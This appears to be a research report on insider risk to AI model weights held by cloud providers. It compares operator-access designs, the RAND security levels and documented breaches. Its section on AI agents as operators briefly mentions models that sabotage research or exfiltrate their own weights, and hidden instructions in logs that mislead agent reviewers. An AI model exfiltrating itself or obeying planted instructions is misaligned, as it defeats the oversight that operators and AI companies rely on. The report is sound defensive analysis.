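Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check a cloud system. In June 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple uses access restrictions similar to Nitro's, omitting remote shells and interactive debugging tools from the servers' software and allowing only predefined, structured logs and measurements to leave a machine.

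Apple lets outsiders check its server software. It records the measurement of every production release in a public log, from which it cannot remove entries unnoticed. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software is in the log can read it. Apple also publishes the software images and the source code for some security-critical parts, and provides tools for researchers to run the software on a Mac. If Apple shipped a release with a hidden login and logged it, researchers could find the login. If Apple didn't log the release, users' devices would not send requests to servers running it.

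Outsiders must still trust Apple to make chips that sign accurate measurements, and they must trust that nobody has physically tampered with those chips. Apple has an independent observer monitor part of its hardware inspection, which is more than most providers offer. It also allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it, so a device may rely on software that researchers have not yet examined.

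Private Cloud Compute protects users' requests rather than a tenant's weights, and Apple owns both the servers and the service. But the same method would work for a tenant's weights. A cloud provider could log measurements of its hypervisor, DPU software and BMC firmware, and the tenant's key service could withhold the weights from any host whose software was missing from the log. The provider would have to disclose code it now keeps secret and log every urgent fix before using it. GPU clouds might find this easier than AWS would, because some already rely on open-source software such as NVIDIA's controller.

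### Audits and ratings of GPU clouds

GPU clouds more often point to audits. The two most common are SOC 2, an American accounting standard, and ISO 27001, an international standard. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor gives an opinion on the controls a company says it has. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company has a system for identifying and managing its security risks.

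For root access, an auditor typically checks that a manager approved each privileged account, that the company reviews the list regularly, and that people who leave lose their accounts. These checks are worthwhile, but neither standard limits how many people may have root or prohibits one person from using it alone. A GPU cloud where fifty engineers can read any tenant's memory could pass if it had approved all fifty and recorded the approvals.

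BMCs are easier to miss. The auditor tests the system as the company has described it, so BMC passwords may go untested if the description covers operating system accounts but omits the management network. A provider that rents space in someone else's data centre can also exclude the landlord's controls from its SOC 2 report. A tenant should therefore read the full report, rather than rely on a badge on the provider's website, and check whether it names the BMC, the DPU and the landlord. Providers usually share the report under a confidentiality agreement.

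SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds, written for prospective customers, go into more technical detail. SemiAnalysis gave CoreWeave its top grade, platinum. The reviewers used a CoreWeave cluster and assessed its security, job scheduling, storage, monitoring, support and cost. CoreWeave simulated hardware errors on the cluster for them.

Nanos and colleagues consider CoreWeave the only GPU cloud with "a hyperscaler mentality" about security. They report that it disables the connections from a host's operating system to its BMC and prevents one BMC from reaching another, whereas some competitors give direct access to BMCs. CoreWeave also checks signed measurements of a machine's firmware before scheduling work on it. This is closer to attestation of the host than anything AWS offers its EC2 tenants, but it helps tenants only if they can verify the result themselves.

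Most of these measures protect the provider and its other customers from a hostile tenant. Some users complained to SemiAnalysis that the restrictions were excessive and blocked ordinary performance measurement tools, which suggests that CoreWeave does enforce them against tenants. Nanos and colleagues do not describe trying to bypass CoreWeave's controls on its own staff, or counting the employees who can use a BMC. A platinum rating is only weak evidence about what an operator's staff can access, though it is good evidence that the cluster works well and that the operator takes security seriously.

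### What to ask a provider

A large AI company can demand more information than the public documents contain, especially before it signs a contract worth billions of dollars. The answers below would be more useful than a general assurance that staff have no access.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|
| How many people can get root on a host, and who approves it? | A list of accounts that an auditor has compared with the live systems | CoreWeave's account of staff logins, which gives no numbers |
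| Can one person use a BMC or DPU alone? | The management network's access rules and logs, plus an outsider's attempt to get around them | Nanos and colleagues on CoreWeave's BMC network |
| Who can change the host's software, or the system that releases it? | An outside review of the build, signing and release systems and their administrators | Redford and Kuan on Nitro, working from a partly redacted document |
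| What is the host running now? | Signed measurements of the hypervisor and firmware, which the tenant's own key service checks | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
| What does that software do? | Published images, or source code that the tenant can compile and compare | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
| Would the tenant learn of an access? | A live copy of the session logs in storage the provider cannot alter | Google's Access Transparency |
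| What happens to failed drives? | Destruction records that list each drive's serial number | AWS's promise to destroy or wipe media before they leave the building |
| Which rules lapse in an emergency or under a legal order? | Contract terms on notice, and a count of past cases | Microsoft's list of exceptions to Customer Lockbox |
| Will these answers hold next year? | A duty to announce changes, and a new outside review after each major one | No clear example |

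## How much insider risk each design leaves

Even if a provider answered all of these questions well, some of its people could still reach the weights. The number who would have to take part in a theft depends on whether the provider removes operator login, requires a second approval, keeps control of the hardware on rented machines, or lets the tenant encrypt the weights to keep the provider from reading them.

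In the table, "one" means a lone insider could plausibly get the weights by that path, "two" means two colluding insiders could, and "leadership" means getting them would require management to order a change to the design. These ratings are judgments based on what providers have published, since nobody has tested the designs side by side. The last column assumes that the tenant keeps the key outside the provider's systems and has checked the code that handles the weights.

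| Access path | No operator login (AWS's Nitro hosts) | Second approval (Google's strictest level) | Provider-held hardware access (bare-metal GPU cloud) | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Leadership | Two, or one during a lockout | One, if staff can log in without approval | Nobody, unless the enclave has a flaw |
| Administrative interface | Leadership | Two | One, if staff can run the tenant's cluster without approval | Nobody, unless the enclave has a flaw |
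| Software deployment | Three, or one whose hidden flaw gets past the reviewers | Two, or one who uses the emergency override | Unknown, because it depends on the provider's code review | Nobody, unless the enclave has a flaw |
| Hardware management through the BMC | Leadership | Probably two | One | Nobody, though one person can switch the host off |
| Physical access | One, with great skill | One, with great skill and a way past the alarms | One, easily if a drive holds an unencrypted copy | One, with a memory probe |
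| What leadership could do | Order a hostile update | Order two people to cooperate | Order one engineer to copy the weights | Attack the hardware in a laboratory |

Every "one" in the table is also an opening for a hacker with a stolen staff account. The designs differ least on physical access.

### An illustrative model

Suppose 200 people at a provider could each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of becoming willing to do so, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat. These numbers are invented to show how the designs compare. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one person becomes willing in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200, or about 2%.

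If every access needs a second person's approval, a lone thief succeeds only when the approver is careless, which happens 5% of the time. The risk from a lone thief is therefore 2% × 5%, or about 0.1%. Two thieves could also approve each other's requests. The 200 people form 19,900 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair become thieves is 1 in 100 million, which adds about 0.02%. The total is about 0.12%, a seventeenth of the risk without approval.

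With these numbers, careless approvals add much more risk than collusion. Halving the rate of careless approvals would reduce the total risk to about 0.07%, while preventing all collusion would only reduce it to 0.1%.

At a higher rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one person turns is 18%. Requiring approval reduces the risk to 2.6%, only a sevenfold improvement, and collusion accounts for about two-thirds of what remains. Nobody has a good basis for choosing between these rates. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their views varied widely on how feasible it is to bribe, extort or plant an employee.

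### When people do not turn independently

A thief can make repeated requests. If each request has a 5% chance of careless approval, ten requests have a 40% chance that at least one gets through, and the total risk rises from 0.12% to about 0.8%. This assumes that a refusal has no consequences. If approvers report half of the requests they refuse, and a report ends the thief's access, the thief's chance of getting a request approved stays below 10% however many times they ask. The option to report a suspicious request, which Google's engineers recommend, therefore greatly reduces the risk from repeated requests.

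A thief may also be able to choose the approver. An average of 5% could mean that everyone is careless once in twenty requests, or that one person in twenty approves everything. In the second case, an insider who knows the team will ask that person. Software that picks the approver at random would prevent this. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes NIST's advice to rotate the duty, which makes it harder to rely on a particular accomplice.

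Foreign governments are a more serious problem for the model because they choose whom to recruit. If a compromised insider has a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague, the risk from collusion rises from about 0.02% to about 0.2%, and the total risk rises to about 0.3%. A government could also place two people on the same team from the start. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough against such an opponent, and list as an open question whether governments will have to help. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

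Whether or not operators can log in, the provider also has a small group of people who run the release system or the approval software. Suppose there are ten of them, and any one could waive the rules alone. The yearly chance that at least one turns against the provider is 0.1%, almost as much as the risk from all 200 operators under the approval rule. On these numbers, removing login instead of requiring approval would cut the total yearly risk from 0.22% to about 0.1%, but the people who remain could compromise far more hosts at once than an operator could.

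Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing joint approval with cryptography as well as software. If the provider splits the update-signing key between people, no single administrator has the complete key. If ten people each decide independently whether to turn against the provider, the chance that two do so in the same year is about 1 in 2 million. The chance would be considerably higher if a government recruited them, and splitting the key doesn't help if both people sign an update they haven't understood.

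Encrypting the weights removes most of the provider's 200 operators from the risk calculation, but someone at the AI company has to manage the keys. Twenty employees who could each release a key alone would carry a risk of 0.2% a year. The AI company has to guard against such employees under every design, but they become the larger danger once the provider's staff can see only encrypted data.

### Documented cases

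There appears to be no public case of a cloud provider's employee stealing a customer's model weights. This is weak evidence that such thefts don't happen, because a careful thief might go unnoticed and a provider that caught one would have reasons to keep it quiet. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, but does not attribute either to a cloud provider's staff.

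In the closest case, in early October 2026, outsiders used internal Fireworks AI credentials to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks runs models for more than 10,000 customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the attackers reached unfinished model weights and were looking for access tokens to resell. They may therefore have reached the weights only incidentally.

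The attackers probably used an administrative interface. Requiring a second approval would have forced them to take over another account or fool a colleague. Removing every command that returns customers' files would have protected the models better, but Fireworks would then have needed another way to help customers with those files.

A second breach later that month went through a provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 23 October criminals attacked the cloud company hosting Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used that company to reach the machines and run their own program. The attack combined an administrative interface with software deployment, and removing operator access is meant to prevent attacks of this kind. If the provider had been unable to start programs on a tenant's machines,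 the attackers would have needed another way in. An approval rule would have helped if they had taken over one operator's account, but not if they controlled the software that enforces the rule.

Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that GPU clouds and companies that run models for others have become targets because of Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If so, the chance that someone misuses a given operator's account is rising, even if operators are as honest as before.

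#### Misuse by staff

The clearest case at a hosting company involves twin brothers, Sohaib and Muneeb Akhter, whose employer provided software to more than 45 US government agencies and hosted data for some of them. Sohaib was convicted in 2026, and the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes the evidence at his trial. In February 2025, Muneeb asked for the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint through a government website. Sohaib looked it up in the database, which stored it as plain text, and someone then used it to log in to that person's email account.

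Later that month the company fired both brothers in an online meeting, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Over the next several hours they deleted about 96 government databases. In an earlier indictment, the Justice Department had also accused them of stealing information.

The brothers acted through an administrative interface, using commands that query and delete databases. Removing login to the host would not have helped if those commands had remained. Requiring approval from an unrelated colleague would probably have stopped both the password lookup and the deletions, but approval from the other twin would have stopped neither. A risk model that treats the twins as independent would have given their collusion a very low probability. An interface that never returned passwords would have prevented the password lookup, and cutting off the brothers' accounts before the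 meeting would probably have prevented the deletions.

A former Cisco engineer also kept access after resigning in April 2018. He later ran code from his own Google Cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines behind Cisco's WebEx Teams service, according to the Justice Department. The deletion shut down more than 16,000 accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million, but no customer data was compromised. He too seems to have used an administrative interface. Requiring a second approval for mass deletion would probably have stopped him, but removing host login would not have, because every design keeps some command for deleting machines. The model's 200 people should therefore include anyone who has left but still has working credentials.

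According to SecureWorld, prosecutors accused Nickolas Sharp, a software engineer at the technology company Ubiquiti, of using company credentials in December 2020 to reach a key in its AWS account. Sharp had administrator access to that account and the highest privileges over the company's code. The access was again through an administrative interface, but Sharp worked for the tenant, so AWS's barriers against its own staff did not apply to him. Requiring a second approval might have stopped the access. However, Sharp was Ubiquiti's cloud lead and was partly responsible for securing its cloud systems, so he might have been able to change the approval rule as well.

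Threatpost recalls reports that Snap employees misused internal tools to look at users' private information and that Facebook fired someone accused of using such access to stalk women. Requiring approval for each lookup would have made both kinds of abuse harder. At the security company Trend Micro, an employee fraudulently gained access to a customer support database, and criminals then used the information to make scam calls. Trend Micro said, in an account quoted in flyingpenguin's *Insider-threat as a Service (IaaS)*, that it learned of the calls in early August 2019 but could not establish that an insider was responsible until the end of October. Approval might not have stopped someone already deceiving colleagues to get access, but a tool that showed support staff one customer at a time would have limited the loss.

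Threatpost also counts the 2019 Capital One breach as an insider threat because the accused had once worked as an engineer at AWS. That alone doesn't show that the breach involved provider access, since a former employee may know how a company's systems work but no longer be able to enter them.

The best example of the software path again involves outsiders. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to help collect credentials from a developer's computer. They then exploited the cloud platform's trust in a software build service whose output it accepted, and had full administrative control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours. Removing staff logins would not have closed this route, because the platform trusted the build service. A second person's approval would have helped only if the platform had required it before granting the build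 service new permissions.

None of the thieves or saboteurs in these cases is reported to have used a BMC or opened a server. Most used tools that the company had built for ordinary work, in systems that run above the host. Limiting what these tools could do would have prevented more of the harm than removing host login alone. This supports the part of AWS's design that restricts commands. But these are only the cases that came to light, and a theft through a BMC might leave fewer traces.

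### AI agents as operators

Cloud companies now give some operator work to AI agents, which can run commands and change code without a person typing each step. A dispute over a December 2025 AWS outage shows how this can weaken an approval rule.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Financial Times text in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites unnamed employees who said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved reportedly did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

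Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says someone had misconfigured a role, the same thing could have happened with any tool, and the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also denies that a second incident affected AWS. According to the company, Kiro by default asks for permission before acting, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

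By either account, one operator's permissions were enough to disrupt a production service. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that some engineers could previously change production systems alone. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. The outage shows that AWS's controls outside the Nitro hosts can depend on someone configuring a role correctly. It did not involve those hosts, so it doesn't contradict AWS's claim about them.

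The two-person rule becomes ambiguous when an AI agent does the work. AWS has published instructions for customers who want agents to repair their systems. In that setup, one agent diagnoses a fault, another changes the code and requests a review, and the system deploys the change once a person approves it, which is the only step that requires a person. If the reviewer can also influence what the agent writes, one dishonest employee could both request and approve a harmful change. A company could prevent this by treating whoever directs the agent as the author and requiring someone else to review the change.

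Using a second agent as the reviewer would not restore independence if both agents run on the same model. A hidden instruction in a log file that misleads the first agent may well mislead the second. The low collusion risk in the risk model depends on people making different mistakes from one another.

Agents may also pursue aims of their own. Thiergart and colleagues classify AI models that might sabotage research or exfiltrate their own weights as a distinct form of insider threat. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat, but they expect defences against it to overlap substantially with defences against governments. They would bar interactive coding on the systems that can read the most sensitive weights, and would run AI-generated experiments in confined environments elsewhere.

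AWS's restricted commands should limit an agent as much as a person, as long as the agent can't write new ones. Encryption against the operator also works whether the operator is a person or an agent. The approval design is the most vulnerable to agents, because they can produce changes faster than people can read them, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to approve a bad change.

### What tenants can add

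Tenants can reduce the number of people who might turn malicious by sending the weights to fewer places. If five providers each have 200 people able to act alone, the model gives a 9.5% chance per year that at least one of them turns malicious, compared with 3.9% for two providers. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on knowing where the copies are.

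If the tenant sends the weights to fewer sites, a provider's operators cannot copy them from a site that never receives them. But an operator or an automatic backup could still create an extra copy within a provider that has the weights. The tenant also loses spare capacity and may have to serve some users from farther away.

Limits on outbound traffic are easier for an operator to evade, at least if the tenant sets them in its own software. RAND recommends enforcing limits in hardware for better-protected systems, and Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit at the boundary of each area that holds weights. A remote operator cannot increase a cable's capacity, but a technician could bypass the limit by connecting another cable.

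Strict transfer limits also make operations harder. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each such area must fit within one facility, and any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that each site could instead train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media.

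A large tenant could also ask for its own pool of hosts, with a short list of named operators. Google similarly sorts its own software into four classes of sensitivity and tries to run them on separate groups of machines. Google does this to stop an attack from spreading between programs, but separate machines would also make it practical to limit who maintains them. If the list cut the number of operators from 200 to 20, the chance that at least one turned malicious would fall from 2% to 0.2%. An operator not on the list would need help from someone who controls it, and the provider's management could add names unless the tenant had to approve each one.

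RAND recommends honeypots, which are decoy systems or files that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. A tenant could store a fake set of weights and raise an alarm if anyone opened it. This might catch an operator searching through storage, as long as the record of the access reached the tenant. It would not catch someone who read the real weights from a running host's memory.

RAND also recommends frequently comparing a system's configuration with a known good copy. A tenant can make this comparison itself on a bare-metal host and might discover an operator's changes to the operating system. The check is less reliable against someone who controls the firmware or the DPU beneath the operating system, because that person may be able to give the checking software false information.

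A tenant that rents a whole building or a locked section of one could send its own employee to accompany the provider's technicians during physical repairs. Thiergart and colleagues would require a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance, including vendors' staff. The provider's executives could not order the tenant's escort to look away, but the escort would need to be able to tell a replacement part from a probe.

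## How removing operator access fits the proposed security levels

RAND's advice on honeypots and traffic limits is part of a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for systems that hold model weights. RAND defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop. It asked experts which of 38 attack methods each class of attacker could carry out, then put most defences at the lowest level whose attackers could use the method they counter. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

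| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Main measures that concern operators |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Only relevant groups have access, and a log records it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | A log of every sensitive action that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Two-person approval, restricted interfaces, two independent layers of security |
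| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone, eight layers |

RAND calls these lists benchmarks rather than a standard, and expects security teams to adapt them. The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which measures improve security the most. The scale therefore does not measure how much security a provider gains by removing operator access alone.

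### Insiders enter at SL3

RAND leaves insiders out of SL2's threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A system could therefore reach SL2 even if any of the provider's operators could copy the weights without help.

At SL3, nobody has standing access to the weights, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this approval, for instance by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they go ahead.

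SL3 bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly. One solution is to give them only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that sends text to the model and returns its answer. Reviewers have to look for indirect leaks, because a function that returns one weight at a time would reveal the whole model to someone who called it often enough. RAND would also let people work freely in a sealed room whose computers have no outside connection.

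Another option is to let people run any code but cap how much data comes out. This could suit operators who cannot predict which commands a repair will need, as long as they cannot change the cap. RAND's example server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 570 years. RAND also suggests a looser cap of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers. Fifty researchers together could copy the model in 40 months, or in four months if a tenth of the data were enough to be useful. RAND recommends allowing for at least that possibility.

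For SL3, RAND says that no third-party service should have access to the weights. Taken literally, this rules out any provider whose staff can open a root session on the host. RAND also says the cloud network should be dedicated to sensitive data, and gives the example "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS". By that example, a model on ordinary AWS servers falls short of SL3 even if AWS's operators cannot access the host.

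SL3 also requires two independent layers of security. A layer counts as independent only if it would still protect the weights after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed.

### Hardware and isolation at SL4 and SL5

From SL4 upward, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the points most critical to security. The weights must be kept in a physically separate setup, which can range from one device to a data centre. Confidential computing protects them while the model runs. The key must be created inside the enclave and never leave it, and the enclave may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. RAND also requires the enclave to resist physical attack, which chipmakers do not yet promise for GPUs.

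Cables or other hardware must limit the data leaving the setup each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For the two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. At four bytes per token, the setup could send out about 800 tokens per second, around 1/400 of the rate allowed by the 10-megabit limit discussed earlier. A company could serve more customers by running many small setups, each with its own copy of the weights, but it would have more copies to guard.

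Every connection to the outside must also pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only requests to run or train the model. A GPU cloud's remote connection to its BMCs would not meet this condition, and neither would the commands that AWS's management services send to the Nitro Controller. Both providers would have to move their management systems inside the protected setup.

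SL4 would also tightly restrict repair staff. RAND would never allow third parties into the protected setup, and would ban laptops, phones and USB sticks in or near it. Even two people entering together would need further approval. Read strictly, these rules would require an AI company to use its own technicians on rented machines. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet its conditions for storing weights at SL4, though "a more boutique service" might.

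Changes to the code that controls access to the weights also have to wait, for example 24 hours, so that several people can see them. This prevents an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. The wait still leaves time for urgent fixes, because SL3 gives companies up to seven days to install critical security updates on production systems.

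SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, or inside specialised devices that can run and fine-tune the model but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Nobody may work on the system without other trusted staff present, and inspectors regularly check the isolated machines for drill holes and replaced cables. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

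### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Their March 2026 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, so it is far from a complete list.

The draft requires two people to approve privileged commands (dual authorization). Each company decides which commands need this approval, with emphasis on those that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must hold the highest of the draft's five internal clearances.

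Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments on the isolated networks that hold weights. The machines there can run only software that is on an approved list and has been tested and cryptographically signed. A root shell would presumably fall under the ban, because the person using it types commands that nobody has tested. The ban also covers the AI company's own researchers, so it goes further than AWS's restrictions, which normally let tenants log in to their own instances. Google's proxy for unusual debugging commands would also be hard to reconcile with these rules, since a colleague's approval is not the same as testing and signing.

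Two people with the highest clearance must be present on the data centre floor at all times. This looks affordable. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 47 interruptions a day. If a tenth of those needed a new part, the pair would supervise about five repairs a day. Finding and vetting enough people for every shift would probably be harder than paying them.

The networks described in the draft have no external connections, so a company could not use them to serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to automating its own AI research. Their rules would therefore apply to an internal research cluster but not to a service such as Bedrock.

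### Emergency access

At SL5, RAND ranks the security of the weights well above keeping the system running. Staff may not break a security rule even during an outage, for example by connecting an outside device to debug a critical fault. There must also be no alternative way to recover a key or get access to the weights, so if the owner loses a key, the data it protects is permanently lost.

If Google's offline SSH keys for lockouts open hosts that hold weights, they are the kind of alternative route that SL5 forbids. Emergency access already conflicts with SL3, which lets nobody bypass two-person approval of sensitive code. Google's emergency flag for unreviewed code would break this rule, even though using it alerts the security team.

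The case for an exception is strongest when lives depend on a fast response. Thiergart and colleagues adopt NIST's text on dual authorization, in which NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety requires immediate action. An outage at an AI company would rarely qualify. Thiergart and colleagues do count availability among their security goals, and have yet to settle, for instance, how to provide backups for network encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail.

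Much of the conflict disappears if emergency access covers the host but not the weights. In an outage like Facebook's, an operator could wipe and restart a host, and the owner's key service could then control whether it receives the weights again. This would suit SL3, and perhaps SL4 if the operator worked inside the protected setup.

It does not solve the problem that losing the key at SL5 could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The owner could keep a second copy under a different key at another isolated site with the same protections. A second copy would be safer than a recovery key that could unlock the original, but it would give attackers a second target.

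### Where each design belongs

A security level describes a whole system, so a provider can't meet one just by controlling its operators. An AI company could rent hosts that no operator can enter and still miss SL2 because a researcher kept a copy of the weights on a laptop. The levels assigned below are judgments based on public documents and cover only how each design handles operators. The level for the encrypted design assumes that the tenant keeps the key outside the provider's systems.

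| Design | Placing | What keeps it from going higher |
|---|---|---|
| No operator login (AWS's Nitro hosts) | SL3 | It relies on AWS's own software releases and does not stop physical attacks |
| Second approval (Google's strictest level) | SL3, if nobody can bypass the approval | Emergency exceptions, and approvers who can misjudge a request |
| Provider-held hardware access (bare-metal GPU cloud) | SL2 | One person may be able to use a BMC or DPU alone |
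| Encrypted weights | SL3, with part of SL4 | Current hardware does not reliably resist physical attack |

AWS's limited commands closely match SL3's restricted interfaces, and its review of software changes fits the two-person rule. The design comes close to SL5 in one respect, because operators have no interactive session on the host, which is similar to what Thiergart and colleagues would require.

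AWS's removal of operator access does not reach SL4, partly because AWS can change the hypervisor software that keeps operators out of memory. AWS's disk encryption also does not meet SL4's rule on keys, because the key that unlocks the disks is in AWS's key management service, outside any enclave.

AWS's protections also count for less under RAND's rule on independent layers than their number suggests. A hostile software release could add a login, so the absence of a login protects the weights only if the controls on releases work. A traffic limit enforced by a Nitro Card would have the same weakness if AWS's pipeline could change the card's firmware. Encryption with a key that the tenant holds, on a processor that checks its own software, would be a second independent layer against AWS's operators. An AI company that wants SL3 therefore has a good reason to combine this encryption with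 AWS's design.

Google's design includes SL3's best-known measure, but RAND's version is stricter. Google usually relies on a teammate's quick approval, whereas RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions, even though this may cause a significant delay. Google's temporary roles do satisfy the rule against standing access. The emergency flag is the clearest obstacle to SL3, but Google could remove it for hosts that hold weights without changing the rest of its system.

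Some bare-metal GPU clouds may be placed too low here, because they publish so little about who can use their hardware controls. CoreWeave's approval feature brings the login path closer to SL3, but an insider may still be able to get in through the BMC or the DPU. A GPU cloud that extended a two-person rule to both could be placed at a higher level.

Encrypting the weights is the only one of the four designs that RAND lists by name as an SL4 measure. It stops even a remote operator with root access, which is more than SL3 requires. But an SL4 system has to withstand intelligence agencies, which could recruit a technician to use a memory probe.

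Removing login also protects secrets that this scale does not cover, such as the techniques in a tenant's training code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to techniques that make AI systems more efficient. Such a technique can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. An operator who could read the training code might therefore learn a valuable technique without sending out any files, and a bandwidth limit designed for terabytes of weights would not prevent this.

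### How few people should have access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND's SL3 benchmark is a compromise that sets a different limit on the number of people for each type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Each new copy of the full weights still needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off, because people can do more of their work without being able to take the weights.

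The objection to limiting access to a few people is much weaker for a provider's operators, who can do most repairs without the weights, than for researchers, who need to experiment on the model. If 200 operators could each copy a tenant's weights, as in the illustrative model of insider risk, there would be ten times as many people able to copy them as RAND's limit allows, even without counting the AI company's own staff. Removing the operators' access would reduce that number without slowing research, except when a fault appears only under the tenant's own workload.

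The experts disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Their views ranged from thinking SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most. Removing operator login mostly burdens the provider's engineers, so AI companies may find it easier to accept than restrictions on their own researchers.

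### What frameworks and the EU code ask of hosting providers

AI companies' public commitments contain little about the people who run the machines they rent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends SL4 for models that automate research and for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025, which did not cover sophisticated insiders.

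Anthropic also plans ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The logs would help catch such behaviour by a hosting provider's staff only if they included the provider's own records, such as who used a BMC. Anthropic lists no separate conditions for these staff among its measures for dangerous capabilities, but it may impose them in private contracts.

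The industry's general advice would rule out some current practices if companies applied it to their providers. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, lists "quorum-based access" among the core security principles in its *Issue Brief*. This requires two or more privileged administrators to cooperate, so a GPU cloud where one engineer can take over a host through its BMC would not satisfy it. Thiergart and colleagues propose writing security requirements into suppliers' contracts and requiring suppliers to pass them on to subcontractors. If a GPU cloud rents its building, this could extend the AI company's rules to the landlord.

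In the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), "provider" means the company that supplies the AI model, not the one that hosts it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code asks providers to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Providers must limit entry to data centres to staff needed there, and inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage them.

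An operator with root on a host that holds weights could clearly obtain such access. Whether the check applies depends on whether a cloud company's employee counts as the AI company's contractor, a question much like the dispute over Anthropic's definition of an insider. If the check applies, an AI company needs a way to confirm that its cloud provider has checked the right people.

None of these requirements obliges a provider to remove operator access. A background check does not stop an operator from copying weights, and a technician who repairs servers has a good reason to be in the building. An AI company could probably meet all the requirements while renting from a GPU cloud whose staff can obtain root. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that following the code is optional, because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the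 EU's AI Act. The overview says the European Commission can enforce the act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

### The levels companies have reached

AI companies do not publish audited security levels. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were still much lower. Thiergart also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which even SL2 forbids.

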